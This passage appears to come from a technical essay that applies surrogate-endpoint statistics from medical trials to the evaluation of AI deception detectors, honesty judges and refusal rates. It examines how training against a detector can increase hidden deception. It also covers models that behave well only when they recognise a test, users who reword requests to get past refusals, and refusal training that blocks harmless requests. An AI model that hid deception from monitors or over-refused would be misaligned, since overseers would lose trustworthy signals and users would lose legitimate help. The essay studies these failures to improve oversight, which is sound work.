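| After, hidden deception doubles | 5% | 90% | 20% | 23.5% |
| After, hidden deception quadruples | 5% | 90% | 40% | 42.5% |

If both rates hold, as the central condition requires, training has removed two-thirds of the deception. If deception among unflagged answers rises to 40 percent, the developer has gained nothing. The detector flags 5 percent of answers in every case, so the developer can't tell from its output alone which one has occurred.

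In theory, training on the detector's verdict can leave these rates unchanged. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, the probabilities of all answers to a prompt with the same score change by the same factor. Unflagged answers all have the same score, so the share of deceptive answers among them stays the same. With a reward of 1 for an unflagged answer and a penalty coefficient β of about 0.39, the share of flagged answers to a prompt with the rates above falls from 40 to 5 percent, and the share of deceptive answers falls to 14 percent. With a weaker penalty, the deceptive share gets closer to 10 percent but never falls below it.

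Actual training may not reach that optimum. It may settle on a narrow range of unflagged answers, and if those are mostly well-disguised lies, the share of unflagged answers that are deceptive rises.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and his co-authors test the central condition in two steps. They first check whether the treatment's effect on the outcome differs between proxy values. If they find no difference, they check whether any effect remains after adjusting for the proxy. A statistically significant result at either step is evidence against the proxy. A non-significant result may only mean that the trial was too small, so the condition is, as Buyse and Molenberghs put it, useful for rejecting a poor surrogate but inadequate for validating a good one.

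Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much of the effect the proxy accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the proxy) / (unadjusted effect).

If the central condition holds, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is one. They suggested accepting a proxy when the lower end of the proportion's 95 percent confidence interval is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

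They tried this on a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. After the first year, 6.9 percent of the men on the drug and 8.8 percent of those on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's estimated effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261, which shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol at one year. The proportion explained is therefore 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. Cholesterol seems to explain some of the benefit, but the interval is too wide to show how much.

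This "proportion" can fall outside the range from zero to one, as the interval reaching 5.91 shows. When deception among unflagged answers doubles to 20 percent, the drop in flags would have cut deception by 28 percentage points at the old rates, but the actual cut is 18.5 points. The adjusted effect is therefore an increase of 9.5 points, and the proportion explained is 1 + 9.5/18.5, or about 1.5. On the log-odds scale, with equal numbers of answers from both models, it is about 1.9. When overall deception rises to 42.5 percent, the total effect is a small increase and the formula gives −56, which makes no sense as a proportion.

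With enough data, the doubled-deception case would pass the suggested rule, since the whole confidence interval around 1.5 could lie above 0.75. The rule is meant to catch treatments whose benefits mostly bypass the proxy. A developer training on a detector has more reason to worry about values above one, because they can mean that deception has become more common among the answers the detector doesn't flag.

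Buyse and Molenberghs explain where such values come from. For continuous measures on standardized scales,

proportion explained = ρ · (effect on proxy) / (effect on outcome),

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and outcome within the treatment groups. If training moves a score by two standard deviations and real honesty by one, and ρ is 0.8, the proportion is 1.6. The formula mixes two different facts, how well the proxy tracks the outcome in individual cases and how the sizes of the two effects compare. They recommend reporting these separately.

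Medical trials can rarely estimate well the proportion of a treatment's effect that a proxy explains. In an eye-disease trial with 190 patients, Buyse and Molenberghs found a proportion of 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75. According to Freedman and his co-authors, if a proxy explains the whole effect and that effect is four times its standard error, a trial has a 92 percent chance of showing that the proxy explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25 percent chance of showing that it explains at least three-quarters. A developer whose test setting reveals which answers are deceptive can get a precise estimate much more easily, because a model can write another 10,000 answers overnight.

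### Common causes of the proxy and the outcome

Another problem, which a larger sample doesn't fix, is that trialists assign the treatment at random but not the proxy. Someone whose cholesterol is low on placebo may differ in many ways from someone whose cholesterol is low because of a drug, so comparing treated and untreated patients with the same cholesterol is no longer a randomized comparison. As Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, randomizing the treatment doesn't remove common causes of the proxy and the outcome.

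Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a small example, here in the notation used above. Let U be an unmeasured trait, such as general good health, and let

S = Z + U and Y = S + U.

Treatment raises the proxy by one unit and the outcome by one unit, and the whole effect passes through the proxy. But U equals S − Z, so Y = 2S − Z. Among patients with the same proxy value, the treated ones have outcomes one unit lower, because more of their proxy value comes from the treatment and less from good health. The central condition therefore fails, and the proportion explained is 2.

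The opposite mistake is also possible. If the treatment has a direct effect as well, so that Y = S + U + Z, then Y = 2S, and the condition holds perfectly even though half of the treatment's effect bypasses the proxy. A trialist who concluded that raising S is what helps patients would expect the same benefit from another drug that raised S by as much, but if that drug had no direct effect, it would deliver only half the benefit.

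How much this matters depends on what the test is for. In Chen's original example, untreated patients whose proxy is one unit higher have outcomes two units higher. Anyone relying on that pattern would expect treatment to improve the outcome by two units, but the outcome improves by only one. So the failed condition is misleading about the mechanism, but it correctly shows that the old relationship overpredicts the benefit.

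With language models, the prompt is an obvious common cause. Suppose half of the prompts put pressure on the model to mislead and half don't, and that 90 percent of flagged answers are deceptive in both halves. The developer rewards unflagged answers, and training reaches the exact optimum with β at about 0.30:

| | Flagged before | Flagged after | Deceptive among unflagged before | Deceptive among unflagged after |
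|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured prompts | 75% | 9.8% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain prompts | 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| All prompts | 40% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The rates haven't changed for either kind of prompt. Yet deception among all unflagged answers has doubled, because almost half of those answers now come from pressured prompts, up from about a fifth. The doubled-deception case from the earlier table can therefore arise without the model learning any new way to deceive.

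The usual remedy is to compare cases that were alike before treatment. Margueritte and colleagues use a modern version of Prentice's condition, in which the outcome must be independent of treatment given both the proxy and characteristics X recorded before treatment. In medicine, X might include age and earlier illnesses, but it could always omit something important. A developer can run both models on identical prompts and compare them prompt by prompt, which removes every common cause that lies in the prompt.

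Analysts who adjust still have choices to make. Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, applied several versions of Prentice's criteria to a trial of the Alzheimer's drug solanezumab, with amyloid in the brain as the proxy and cognitive decline as the outcome. When they varied the measures and adjustments within reasonable limits, the widths of the confidence intervals differed by a factor of up to 17.

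### Principal surrogacy

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different solution in 2002. Every patient has two possible proxy values, S(1) if treated and S(0) if not, although a trial reveals only one of them. They grouped patients by this pair. Treatment can't change which pair a patient has, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is still a randomized comparison. They defined a proxy as a principal surrogate if treatment has no average effect on the outcome in the groups where it has no effect on the proxy.

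Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* (2008), call this property average causal necessity. Write risk₁(s₁, s₀) for the risk under treatment among patients with S(1) = s₁ and S(0) = s₀, and risk₀(s₁, s₀) for the same patients' risk without treatment. Necessity requires

risk₁(s₁, s₀) = risk₀(s₁, s₀) whenever s₁ = s₀.

They add a second requirement, average causal sufficiency, which is met if there is some amount C such that whenever treatment changes the proxy by more than C, it also changes the risk. For a vaccine, this could mean that raising antibodies past a certain level is enough to protect people. They suggest plotting the difference in risk for every pair of proxy values, which also shows whether larger effects on the proxy go with larger effects on the outcome.

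These definitions avoid the unfair comparison in Prentice's test, but they depend on a patient's results both with and without the drug, and researchers can observe only one of the two. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, therefore assume that the data only partly determine the link between a patient's two sets of possible results, and they look for conclusions that hold under every link they consider plausible. Gilbert and Hudgens found an easier special case. People who haven't had an HIV vaccine have almost no immune response specific to HIV, so S(0) is known for everyone. Researchers can then use a related measurement taken before the trial to estimate the response each person on placebo would have had to the vaccine.

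Researchers also disagree about whether principal surrogacy is the right goal. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) cites counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in which one proxy reliably predicts the treatment's effect but isn't a principal surrogate, and another is a principal surrogate but useless for prediction.

Language models remove much of the difficulty of observing both results, because a developer can keep the old version and give both versions the same prompt. Take 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each from each version, and the case in which deception among unflagged answers doubles. The totals are compatible with two quite different histories:

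| Prompts | Number | Deceptive before | After, if old lies escape the flag | After, if new lies appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Flagged only before | 350 | 315 | 130 | 35 |
| Never flagged | 600 | 60 | 60 | 155 |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 235 | 235 |

In both histories, 190 of the 950 answers unflagged after training are deceptive, so Prentice's test gives the same result. In the first history, the detector no longer flags some old lies, but deception is unchanged wherever the flag is unchanged, so the detector satisfies causal necessity. In the second, new lies have appeared on prompts that were never flagged, so necessity fails. A developer might retrain the detector in the first history and look for a side effect of the training in the second. But necessity is a limited safety standard, since the detector meets it in the first history while missing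 130 lies on prompts it used to flag.

This analysis needs more than one answer per prompt, because a model's output is usually partly random and a flag can appear or disappear by chance. Sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing the share flagged would reduce that noise.

### Probes, honesty scores and refusals

Checking Prentice's condition requires both the score and the truth for the same response. Schultzberg points out that ordinary evaluations of commercial products don't provide this, because the score describes a test answer while the outcome describes a live user's behaviour. Likewise, an overall honesty score on a test set isn't matched to the honesty of individual responses in deployment. A developer can check the condition only in test settings built so that the truth is known, such as those using models trained to keep a secret and deny having it.

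For a probe, the check works as in the flagged-answers example, but the developer can divide the readout into several bands if a single threshold loses too much detail. An honesty benchmark such as MASK needs a separate measure of whether an answer is a lie, because the benchmark's verdict is the proxy and can't also serve as the outcome. For that measure, the developer needs either human labels based on the whole transcript or a model whose beliefs are known in advance.

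A refusal rate is the closest of the three to a medical proxy, because refusing a harmful request actually prevents the harm in that conversation. It is less certain what happens when the model doesn't refuse. Suppose it refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives real help with half of the other 20, so 10 people get help. Training then raises refusals to 95. If the model still gives real help with half of the requests it doesn't refuse, two or three people get help. If the five remaining requests all come from people who have found a wording that works, all five get help. Someone who is refused can also try again in a new conversation, so the measurement should cover the person's whole attempt rather than one response.

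The central condition is harder to satisfy for probes and honesty judges than for cholesterol, because high cholesterol precedes a heart attack and helps cause it, while a detector flags deception after it happens and plays no part in causing it. Prentice briefly considered later measurements that stand in for earlier outcomes, and thought the same condition would apply. In the flagged-answers example, the detector catches 36 of every 42 deceptive answers and wrongly flags 4 of every 58 honest ones. Suppose better training data, chosen without using the detector, cuts deception to 14 percent and these error rates stay the same. The detector now flags about 18 percent of answers. Only 67 percent of the flagged answers are deceptive, as are 2.4 percent of the unflagged ones. The central condition fails and the proportion explained is about 0.63, even though the detector is as accurate as before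 and the model is much more honest.

A failed test should therefore worry the developer if deception among unflagged answers has risen, because the old rates then overstate the improvement, but if it has fallen, they understate it. In the example, the developer can also tell without new labels that at least one of the detector's error rates has changed. At the original rates, the detector would flag 6.9 percent of a perfectly honest model's answers, and more if some were deceptive, yet it now flags only 5 percent. Either it flags a smaller share of honest answers than before, or it misses more than 95 percent of deceptive ones, and the flag rate alone doesn't show which.

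Because a non-significant test proves little, a developer should decide in advance how large an increase in hidden deception would be acceptable and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the rate of hidden deception is near 10 percent, estimating the change to within two percentage points takes about 1,700 unflagged answers from each model. Estimating the change among flagged answers to within five points takes about 280 flagged answers from each model. A trained model that is flagged 5 percent of the time would have to produce about 5,500 answers to yield that many.

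Failures of Prentice's criterion can distort an estimate even when they are too small to detect. Chen used an earlier proxy to estimate the effect on purchases in an email-marketing experiment on 64,000 customers. The estimate was off by 24.9 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2 percent of the time. A statistical check for the failure detected it in only 11 percent of the runs. The check did detect the failure in an experiment with 14 million users.

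### A new check for each training method

Prentice hoped that evidence for a surrogate might extend to closely related treatments. If advanced cancer were a valid proxy for one mammography programme, trialists might use it to compare variations of that programme. Freedman and his co-authors would extend a validated proxy to other treatments thought to work through the same pathway. But training methods that use the same score can act through different pathways. Imitating a fixed set of approved answers, reinforcement learning on a judge's verdict and direct adjustment of the activations that a probe reads could all cut flags to 5 percent, yet leave different rates of deception among the unflagged answers. The same method may also give a different result if it runs ten times longer, so a check after a short run doesn't validate the proxy for a long one.

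Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many proxies would pass, because a proxy must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment compared. He cited a large trial that lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

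One practical difficulty is that checking the condition requires measuring the true outcome, and a developer who has done that doesn't need a proxy in that setting. The check is useful only if the rates found in testing also hold in deployment, where the developer has the score but usually can't measure the true outcome. Prompts that pressure a model to lie may be much more common in one setting than in the other. As the pressured-prompt example shows, a change in the mix of prompts can double the rate of hidden deception without changing how the model answers a given prompt.

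## How a proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse

A proxy that fails Prentice's test may only misstate the size of a benefit, but in the worst case the intervention does harm. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the proxy and the proxy has a positive effect on the outcome, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. CAST is the standard example. Other papers, such as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use a looser definition in which the proxy only has to be positively associated with the outcome.

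The 2007 paper showed that the paradox can occur even with a proxy that meets Prentice's central condition or counts as a principal surrogate. For example, in the earlier notation, let S = Z + U and Y = S − 2U − 2Z. Treatment raises the proxy by one unit, and raising the proxy by one unit with U and Z held fixed improves the outcome by one unit. But U equals S − Z, so Y simplifies to −S. Prentice's condition therefore holds exactly, yet treatment lowers the outcome by one unit. A plot of the data would at least give a warning here, since patients with higher proxy values do worse. In the cases below, higher proxy values are associated with better outcomes, so a plot would be falsely reassuring.

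Tyler VanderWeele, in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), traced the paradox to three sources. The treatment may do harm by a path that bypasses the surrogate, a common cause may explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated, or the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists these as questions to ask about a proposed surrogate.

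One sum covers all of these. For each case, meaning a patient or a prompt, let a be the change that the intervention makes to the proxy, b the change in the outcome per unit of proxy, and d the effect on the outcome that bypasses the proxy. If the effects simply add up,

change in average outcome = average(a·b) + average(d)
= average(a) · average(b) + covariance(a, b) + average(d).

Training can make the outcome worse even if it raises the proxy and raising the proxy helps on average. The product of those two average effects is positive, but a large enough harm through routes other than the proxy can outweigh it. So can a large enough negative covariance between the two effects, which occurs when training tends to raise the proxy most where raising it helps least. If the estimated benefit of raising the proxy comes from a correlation produced by a common cause, even the sign of the product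 is in doubt.

### Harm that bypasses the proxy: torcetrapib

People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. Its large trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, and the investigators randomly assigned half to take torcetrapib as well. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives these results, with the biomarker changes measured at 12 months:

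| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| HDL cholesterol | +34.2 mg/dl | +0.5 mg/dl |
| LDL cholesterol | −21.5 mg/dl | +0.9 mg/dl |
| Systolic blood pressure | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Major cardiovascular events | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
| Other deaths | 40 | 20 |

Torcetrapib improved two respected biomarkers but raised the rate of death by 58 percent. The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but stopped after a median of 550 days. MDedge reported that an interim count had found 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it.

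Increased blood pressure, the obvious explanation, doesn't explain the deaths well, because patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often (0.9 percent) than the rest (1.5 percent). Deaths were more common among patients whose potassium fell or whose bicarbonate rose. Both changes are typical of too much aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt, and torcetrapib raised aldosterone. Rader (2007) judged that such off-target effects probably contributed to the harm, since aldosterone also inflames blood vessels and impairs their lining. These comparisons are weak evidence because potassium loss was not randomly assigned, and the patients who lost potassium may have been sicker. The investigators could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself, but later trials of three other CETP inhibitors (dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib) found no similar rise in deaths,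 which makes torcetrapib's own side effects the likelier cause.

No amount of cholesterol data could have revealed the harm. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally that if researchers never observe the treatment and the outcome together, the data cannot identify an effect that bypasses the surrogate. A developer who trains on a refusal rate and then measures only refusals is in the same position. Suppose the training prevents 15 harmful answers in every 10,000 conversations but also makes the model more likely to obey malicious instructions planted in web pages, which leads to 20 harmful actions. Even if the refusal rate measured the prevented answers perfectly, it would give the developer no information about the harmful actions.

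### A common cause of proxy and outcome

HDL may also have been a weak proxy because much of its link with healthy arteries probably comes from things that affect both, such as exercise and body weight. That would help explain why evacetrapib more than doubled the HDL of high-risk patients in the ACCELERATE trial (2017) without reducing their cardiovascular events.

A common cause by itself usually makes raising the proxy useless rather than harmful, because the proxy has no effect on the outcome. For the outcome to get worse by this route alone, raising the proxy must do some damage that the common cause hides. For example, suppose an honesty judge rewards caveats. Careful reasoning adds one caveat to an answer and leaves the reader two units better informed, but the caveat itself takes away half a unit by obscuring the point. In the original model's answers, one more caveat therefore goes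 with a gain of 1.5 units. Training that adds a caveat to every answer without any more careful reasoning raises the score and leaves readers half a unit worse informed.

A developer could expose this error by randomly adding or removing caveats in otherwise identical answers and asking raters what they had learned. This is much easier than changing one blood component and nothing else.

### Refusals that rise in the wrong cases

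The least intuitive source of the paradox is a mismatch between the cases where the proxy changes and the cases where it matters, since this requires neither a side effect nor a common cause. Suppose a developer is training a model to handle a set of requests better, of which 60 percent are harmless but look harmful and 40 percent are harmful but look harmless. Answering a harmless request is worth 0.5, answering a harmful one is worth -2, and refusing either is worth 0. The original model answers everything. Training then makes it refuse all the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones.

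| Requests | Share | Change in refusal | Benefit per unit of refusal | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, look harmful | 60% | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful, disguised | 40% | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Refusal rises by 0.6 on average and a refusal improves the outcome by 0.5 on average, so multiplying the two averages predicts a gain of 0.3. The outcome falls by 0.3 instead, because the covariance between the two quantities is −0.6. The predicted gain would have been correct if refusal had risen by the same 0.6 for both kinds of request.

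In the trained model's logs, refusing would look better than answering. Refused requests have an average outcome of 0 and answered ones an average of −2, because every request the model still answers is harmful. This gap is not evidence for more refusal training, because it comes from comparing harmless requests with harmful ones.

Training can easily produce this pattern. An update most readily increases refusals of prompts that resemble the harmful examples in the training data, and people who disguise a request write it to avoid that resemblance. In this example, training would have to make the model refuse 37.5 percent of the disguised requests to keep the outcome from getting worse.

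Many people can be worse off even when the average outcome improves. If the model learned to refuse half of the disguised requests, the average outcome would improve by 0.1 and the averages would no longer show the paradox. But the 60 percent of people with harmless requests would still be worse off. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines a version of the paradox for this situation, which occurs when the treatment harms more individuals on the outcome than on the proxy. The paper derives upper and lower bounds from observed data that can sometimes establish whether this has occurred, but in other cases the data are compatible with either answer.

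### Intensive glucose lowering: a harm without an agreed cause

The ACCORD trial is harder to assign to one of these sources. People with type 2 diabetes and higher blood glucose have more heart disease and die earlier, so the investigators tested whether bringing glucose close to normal would help. They recruited 10,251 patients with cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it, and measured glucose by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average level over two or three months. The median HbA1c at the start was 8.1 percent. Doctors aimed for below 6.0 percent in the 5,128 patients assigned to intensive treatment and for 7.0 to 7.9 percent in the 5,123 assigned to standard treatment.

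Within a year the medians were 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group, so intensive treatment had improved the proxy substantially. The investigators stopped intensive treatment in February 2008, after an average of three and a half years. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a relative increase of 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 46). Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group, so the treatment probably did some good as well.

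Bonds and colleagues concluded in the *BMJ* in 2010 that dangerously low blood glucose did not appear to account for the difference in deaths between ACCORD's intensive and standard treatment groups. Episodes that required medical help affected 10.5 percent of the intensive group and 3.5 percent of the standard group. These episodes were associated with a higher risk of death in both groups, but among patients who had experienced them, those on intensive treatment died less often. Weight gain and the combinations of drugs remain possible causes. ACCORD compared whole treatment strategies, so it can't isolate the effect of any one drug.

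Riddle and colleagues reported in *Diabetes Care* the same year that, unexpectedly, intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7 percent. If the treatment caused this difference, it mostly harmed patients whose glucose stayed high even as their doctors kept intensifying treatment. Those patients would have faced the drugs' risks with little change in the proxy. Glucose may also be hardest to lower in people who are already very ill. Either way, patients with lower HbA1c still tended to live longer in the trial, even though trying to lower it raised the death rate.

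### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox. With higher values of S and Y being better, they are:

- **Association.** P(Y > y | S = s) rises with s, in each group. Better scores go with better outcomes.
- **Shift.** P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s. The intervention raises the whole distribution of scores, as well as the average.
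- **Residual effect.** P(Y > y | S = s, Z = 1) ≥ P(Y > y | S = s, Z = 0) for every s. At any given score, outcomes with the intervention are at least as good as outcomes without it.

Two steps show why these conditions are enough. First, we replace each of the trained model's answers with one of the original model's answers that has the same score. Under the residual condition, this can't improve outcomes. Second, we change the distribution of scores to match the original model's. This lowers the scores, and lower scores go with worse outcomes, so outcomes again don't improve. The result is the original model's distribution of answers, so the original model does no better than the trained one.

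The residual condition is a one-sided version of Prentice's central condition. It allows the rate of deception among unflagged answers to fall but not to rise. In the refusal example, the association and shift conditions hold for the trained model, but the residual condition fails because the average outcome among answered requests drops from −0.5 to −2.

A developer can check the shift condition during a training run without labels, by comparing the full distribution of scores with the original model's. The condition fails if the share of answers in the lowest score band grows, even if the average honesty score rises. Checking the association condition requires answers at several score levels whose truth is known, which a developer can collect before training starts and again at each saved version of the model. Checking the residual condition requires the same kind of labels for the trained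 model, so a developer can't do it before training. If the labelled tests cover only conversations, they can't detect harm done while the model is browsing the web.

In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) object that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation doesn't mean that the intervention did harm. Like Prentice's condition, they can be tested only where someone has measured the outcome. They therefore protect a new study only if the relationship between proxy and outcome stays the same, which Hsiao and colleagues call unlikely. For measures with only two values, *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* offers conditions that use only observed data. These largely remove the ambiguity about violations, but they don't ensure that an old relationship holds in a new setting.

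### Estimating the risk when the conditions can't be tested

In recent work, Hsiao, Tian and Parast accept that the relationship will change and ask how much change it would take to turn a benefit into a harm. They start from one earlier study and generate many alternative curves linking proxy to outcome, some close to the observed curves and some further away. The new result is fairly safe if only extreme departures from the observed curves produce harm, but not if slight ones do.

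With only one earlier study, the analyst has to guess how far the curves might move. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate how far they might move from several earlier studies. They fit an average curve for the treated group and another for the untreated group, and measure how much individual studies depart from each. They then draw random curves for the new study, perhaps 500 times, apply them to the proxy values observed there, and count how often the predicted effect on the outcome is negative. They call this share the resilience probability, which is a confusing name because a high value means a greater risk that the treatment makes the outcome worse.

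The method worked well in simulations with ten earlier studies and flexible curves. It gave 0.57 on average where the true probability of harm was 0.59, and 0.03 where the true probability was 0.03. But when Hsiao and Parast fitted straight lines to curved data, it gave 0.84 where the true probability was 0.08. In one of their high-risk settings, the average curves were straight lines, and the risk arose because the new study's proxy values lay in a different range from those of the earlier studies, as happens when a model is trained on a score.

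Their example with real data is less convincing. They treated each psychiatrist's patients in a schizophrenia trial as a separate study and used a short symptom scale as a proxy for a longer one. The estimated probability of harm was 0.15 for a psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and 0.02 for one whose patients improved on both scales. The order is right, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the data barely distinguish the two.

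Hsiao and Parast's method assumes that the new study's curves come from the same process as the old ones. Training on the score itself breaks that assumption, which is a more serious problem for a training decision than wide error bars. They acknowledge that their estimate may fail if some mechanism changes the proxy values and the curves together, as reinforcement learning on a judge's score can.

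Liu and colleagues choose the proxy weighting that performs best under the least favourable link between patients' treated and untreated results. Ignoring the proxy has a value of zero. If the data can't rule out that patients who gain more on the proxy tend to gain less on the outcome, the chosen weight shrinks towards zero. A proxy given zero weight may still be good, but there isn't enough evidence in the data to validate it.

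They also caution that a positive result does not by itself rule out the ordinary paradox. Suppose training raises the score by five units on 10 percent of prompts, and the outcome on those prompts improves by one. On the other 90 percent, the score stays the same and the outcome falls by 0.2. The score and the outcome improve on the same prompts, so they are positively aligned under the paper's definition. But the average score rises by 0.5 while the average outcome falls by 0.08.

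Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study a medical problem that closely parallels using a probe. They consider an AI model trained on untreated patients to predict heart failure from electrocardiograms, and ask when the change in its prediction after treatment measures the treatment's effect. Some of the required assumptions are testable, including that recordings like the treated patients' could have appeared in the training data. The crucial assumption, that a given recording still implies the same risk after treatment, is not testable. It holds only if whatever the treatment does to the heart shows up in the recording. A developer can likewise test whether the trained model's activations resemble those the probe learned from, but resemblance doesn't show that they still mean the same thing.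 When the assumptions are doubtful, Dean and colleagues use a small number of observed outcomes to correct the predictions.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways a proxy can fail when someone selects for a high value of it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Their list only partly overlaps with VanderWeele's list of reasons why an effect on a proxy might mislead.

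| Variant | What goes wrong | Closest source of the surrogate paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | None |
| Extremal | A relationship seen at ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Mismatch of cases, in part |
| Causal | Proxy and outcome go together without the proxy causing the outcome | Common cause |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims games the measure | None |

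Causal Goodhart is nearly the same idea as VanderWeele's common cause, and the caveats example illustrates both. In regressional Goodhart, picking the highest scorer tends to pick an option whose score is inflated by error, such as the best of 20 equally honest models or the dose that did best in a company's small biomarker trial. If the errors are modest and unrelated to quality, the chosen option is worse than its score suggested but no worse than average, so the result is disappointing but the outcome doesn't get worse as the proxy improves.

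In both extremal Goodhart and the refusal example, the proxy moves where its usual relationship to the outcome doesn't hold. In the refusal example, the difference is in the kind of request, and the scores need not be extreme. Riddle found that the excess deaths were not among the patients with the lowest glucose, which counts against treating the push below doctors' usual target range as a medical case of extremal Goodhart.

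In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case in which the proxy rewards a real cause of success, yet maximizing it gives the worst possible result. An agent starts in a neutral state, must pass through an intermediate step with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a reward of 20, after which it returns to the start. If the agent takes 100 moves on average to get from the start to the intermediate step, repeating this loop earns about 0.19 per move. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives the intermediate step a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the proxy, the full loop earns about 0.21 per move and staying at the intermediate step earns 1. The agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there permanently, with a true reward of −1 per move. Before optimization, time spent at that step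 would have been a fair sign of progress, because agents passed through it on the way to the goal.

The list has no separate variant for harm that bypasses the proxy. Torcetrapib would have been just as dangerous if nobody had measured HDL. Selection on the proxy contributes by not checking for such harms, so a developer can't find them by studying the score.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something learns what the proxy measures and adapts to it. A drug such as encainide cannot adapt to what a heart recorder counts, although a company may choose a flattering endpoint. People who want harmful help from a model can see which wordings it refuses and try others, so the link between refusal and safety weakens after testing ends. A model could also become an adversary if its aims conflicted with its developer's and it behaved well only when it recognized a test. Training can reward answers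 that fool a judge even when the model has no such aims. The remedy for that failure is a better judge or less optimization against it, but an adversary may adapt to the better judge too.

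## Predicting outcome changes across many interventions

A developer can check Prentice's condition, or the conditions that exclude the surrogate paradox, only by measuring the true outcome of the intervention in question. Trialists can also judge a proxy by looking at earlier interventions. If many treatments changed both the proxy and the outcome, and the size of one change predicted the size of the other, a new treatment's effect on the proxy may be enough to forecast its effect on the outcome. Statisticians call this relationship between the two effects trial-level association.

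### From one trial to many

In 1998 Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion explained with its two components: the correlation ρ between proxy and outcome within treatment groups, and the relative effect. The relative effect is a treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the proxy.

A trialist can calculate the relative effect from a single trial, but one trial is too little evidence to trust it. If a treatment raises the proxy by 10 units and the outcome by 6, the relative effect is 0.6, and the trialist would predict that another treatment that raises the proxy by 5 units will raise the outcome by 3. The only evidence for that prediction is one pair of numbers. Margueritte and colleagues point out that a match between proxy and outcome in one trial proves little, because almost any measure that the treatment changes will reproduce its average effect on the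 outcome when multiplied by a suitable constant.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, therefore extended the approach to many trials. Their model has two levels. The lower level describes patients. For patient j in trial i,

S_ij = m_Si + τ_Si · Z_ij + e_Sij

Y_ij = m_Yi + τ_Yi · Z_ij + e_Yij

Z, S and Y are the treatment, proxy and outcome, as before. The m terms are the trial's average proxy and outcome without treatment, and τ_Si and τ_Yi are the treatment's effects on the proxy and outcome. The e terms are each patient's residuals, and their squared correlation is the unit-level R².

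The upper level describes trials. Each trial's pair of effects comes from a joint normal distribution with means μ_S and μ_Y, variances V_S and V_Y, and covariance C. The trial-level R² is

R² = C² / (V_S · V_Y),

the share of the variation in outcome effects that the proxy effects account for. If a new treatment changes the proxy by x, the expected change in the outcome is

μ_Y + (C / V_S)(x − μ_S),

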